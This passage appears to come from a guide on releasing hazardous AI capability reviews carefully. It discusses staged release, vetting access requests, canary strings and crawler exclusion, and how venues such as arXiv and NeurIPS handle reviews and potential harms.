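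Partnership on AI distinguishes several kinds of delay, which suit different worries. An author might wait until a particular safeguard exists, set a release date in advance to limit the delay, or wait for an event, such as another group being about to publish the same thing. For a review, that event could be the publication of a well-known survey covering the same papers, since withholding the review would then protect little. Authors who fear losing credit can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but authors can later use it to prove that the text existed when the hash was published.

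Requests for access are hard to vet. Anyone can claim to be an alignment researcher, and checking such claims takes time and invites accusations of gatekeeping. Partnership on AI observes that anyone can likewise claim to work on detecting fake video. Many real alignment researchers also work at companies that build capable models. The reviewer can ask them not to share the text with colleagues, but can't stop them from remembering it. But access on request lets critics see the review, which private circulation among friends usually doesn't, and the reviewer learns who is interested.

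Measures against automated collection vary in strength. Website owners can publish a file asking crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. An author can also put a canary string in the text, a unique run of characters that lets developers filter the document out of their training data. If they don't filter it, someone may later be able to get the model to complete the string, which is evidence that it was trained on the document, but this check comes too late to prevent that. A login requirement keeps out most crawlers, but a reader can still paste the text into an AI assistant. All these measures make the review harder for alignment researchers to find, including those who now do much of their reading through AI tools.

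Published information cannot be recalled, whatever the form of release. Conjecture tells its staff to assume that anything they have made public will stay public. Deleting a post can also draw attention to it (the Streisand effect). An author who discovers a hazardous passage after publication may do better to replace it quietly during a routine revision, although this helps only with future readers.

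This is the case for staged release, in which an author shares a text with a small group first and widens access only after further checks. A reviewer might send a plan to one colleague, a full draft to an outside reader with experience of training models, and a revised draft to five alignment researchers who need the answer. If none of them objects within a month, the reviewer posts it on a forum. Without a deadline, one slow reader could delay publication indefinitely. The reviewer can easily stop at any step, and a problem found at the second step has reached only two people. A review that follows a narrow scope rule and covers famous papers carries too little risk to need all these steps, and one outside reader would be enough.

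### What publication venues require

A reviewer who wants an academic audience must also meet a venue's requirements. arXiv, the repository where most machine learning researchers post their papers, changed its practice for computer science on 31 October 2025. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), review articles and position papers must now pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before they are submitted to arXiv.

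The reason was the quality of submissions. arXiv had received a large number of AI-generated papers, and 404 Media quotes its complaint that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The Decoder reports that arXiv will rely more on outside peer review and may extend the practice to other subjects if they see similar surges. These accounts don't cover whether a review might help someone build more capable systems.

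The rule could still affect hazards by accident. It delays review papers and keeps some of them off a site that researchers and AI search tools use heavily. But peer reviewers are likely to want what a cautious author has left out: a complete list of papers, a comparison of the methods and an opinion about which ones work. An annotated bibliography without such opinions is fairly harmless, though a poor paper. Revising it in response to reviewers' comments may improve the paper but also make it more useful to a capabilities team.

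Authors can also post their reviews elsewhere. Stanford Libraries responded by pointing Stanford authors to the university's own repository, where they can post a review immediately and get a permanent identifier for it. A forum post needs no such approval.

Other venues have addressed harm more directly. According to Partnership on AI, NeurIPS began requiring authors to consider the broader social impact of their research, good and bad. In principle this could include the effects of a survey, but it relies on authors to assess their own work, and according to the guidance, few researchers are trained in risk assessment. In biology, a group of journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for information that is especially prone to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped to lift the unilateralist's curse in that field, although the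 agreement was not legally binding.

None of these rules deals specifically with reviews whose sources are all public. The 2009 executive order on classified information covered compilations, but only of information under the US government's control. Other laws or venues may go further. For a typical capabilities review on a forum, the author and anyone they choose to ask decide whether to release it.
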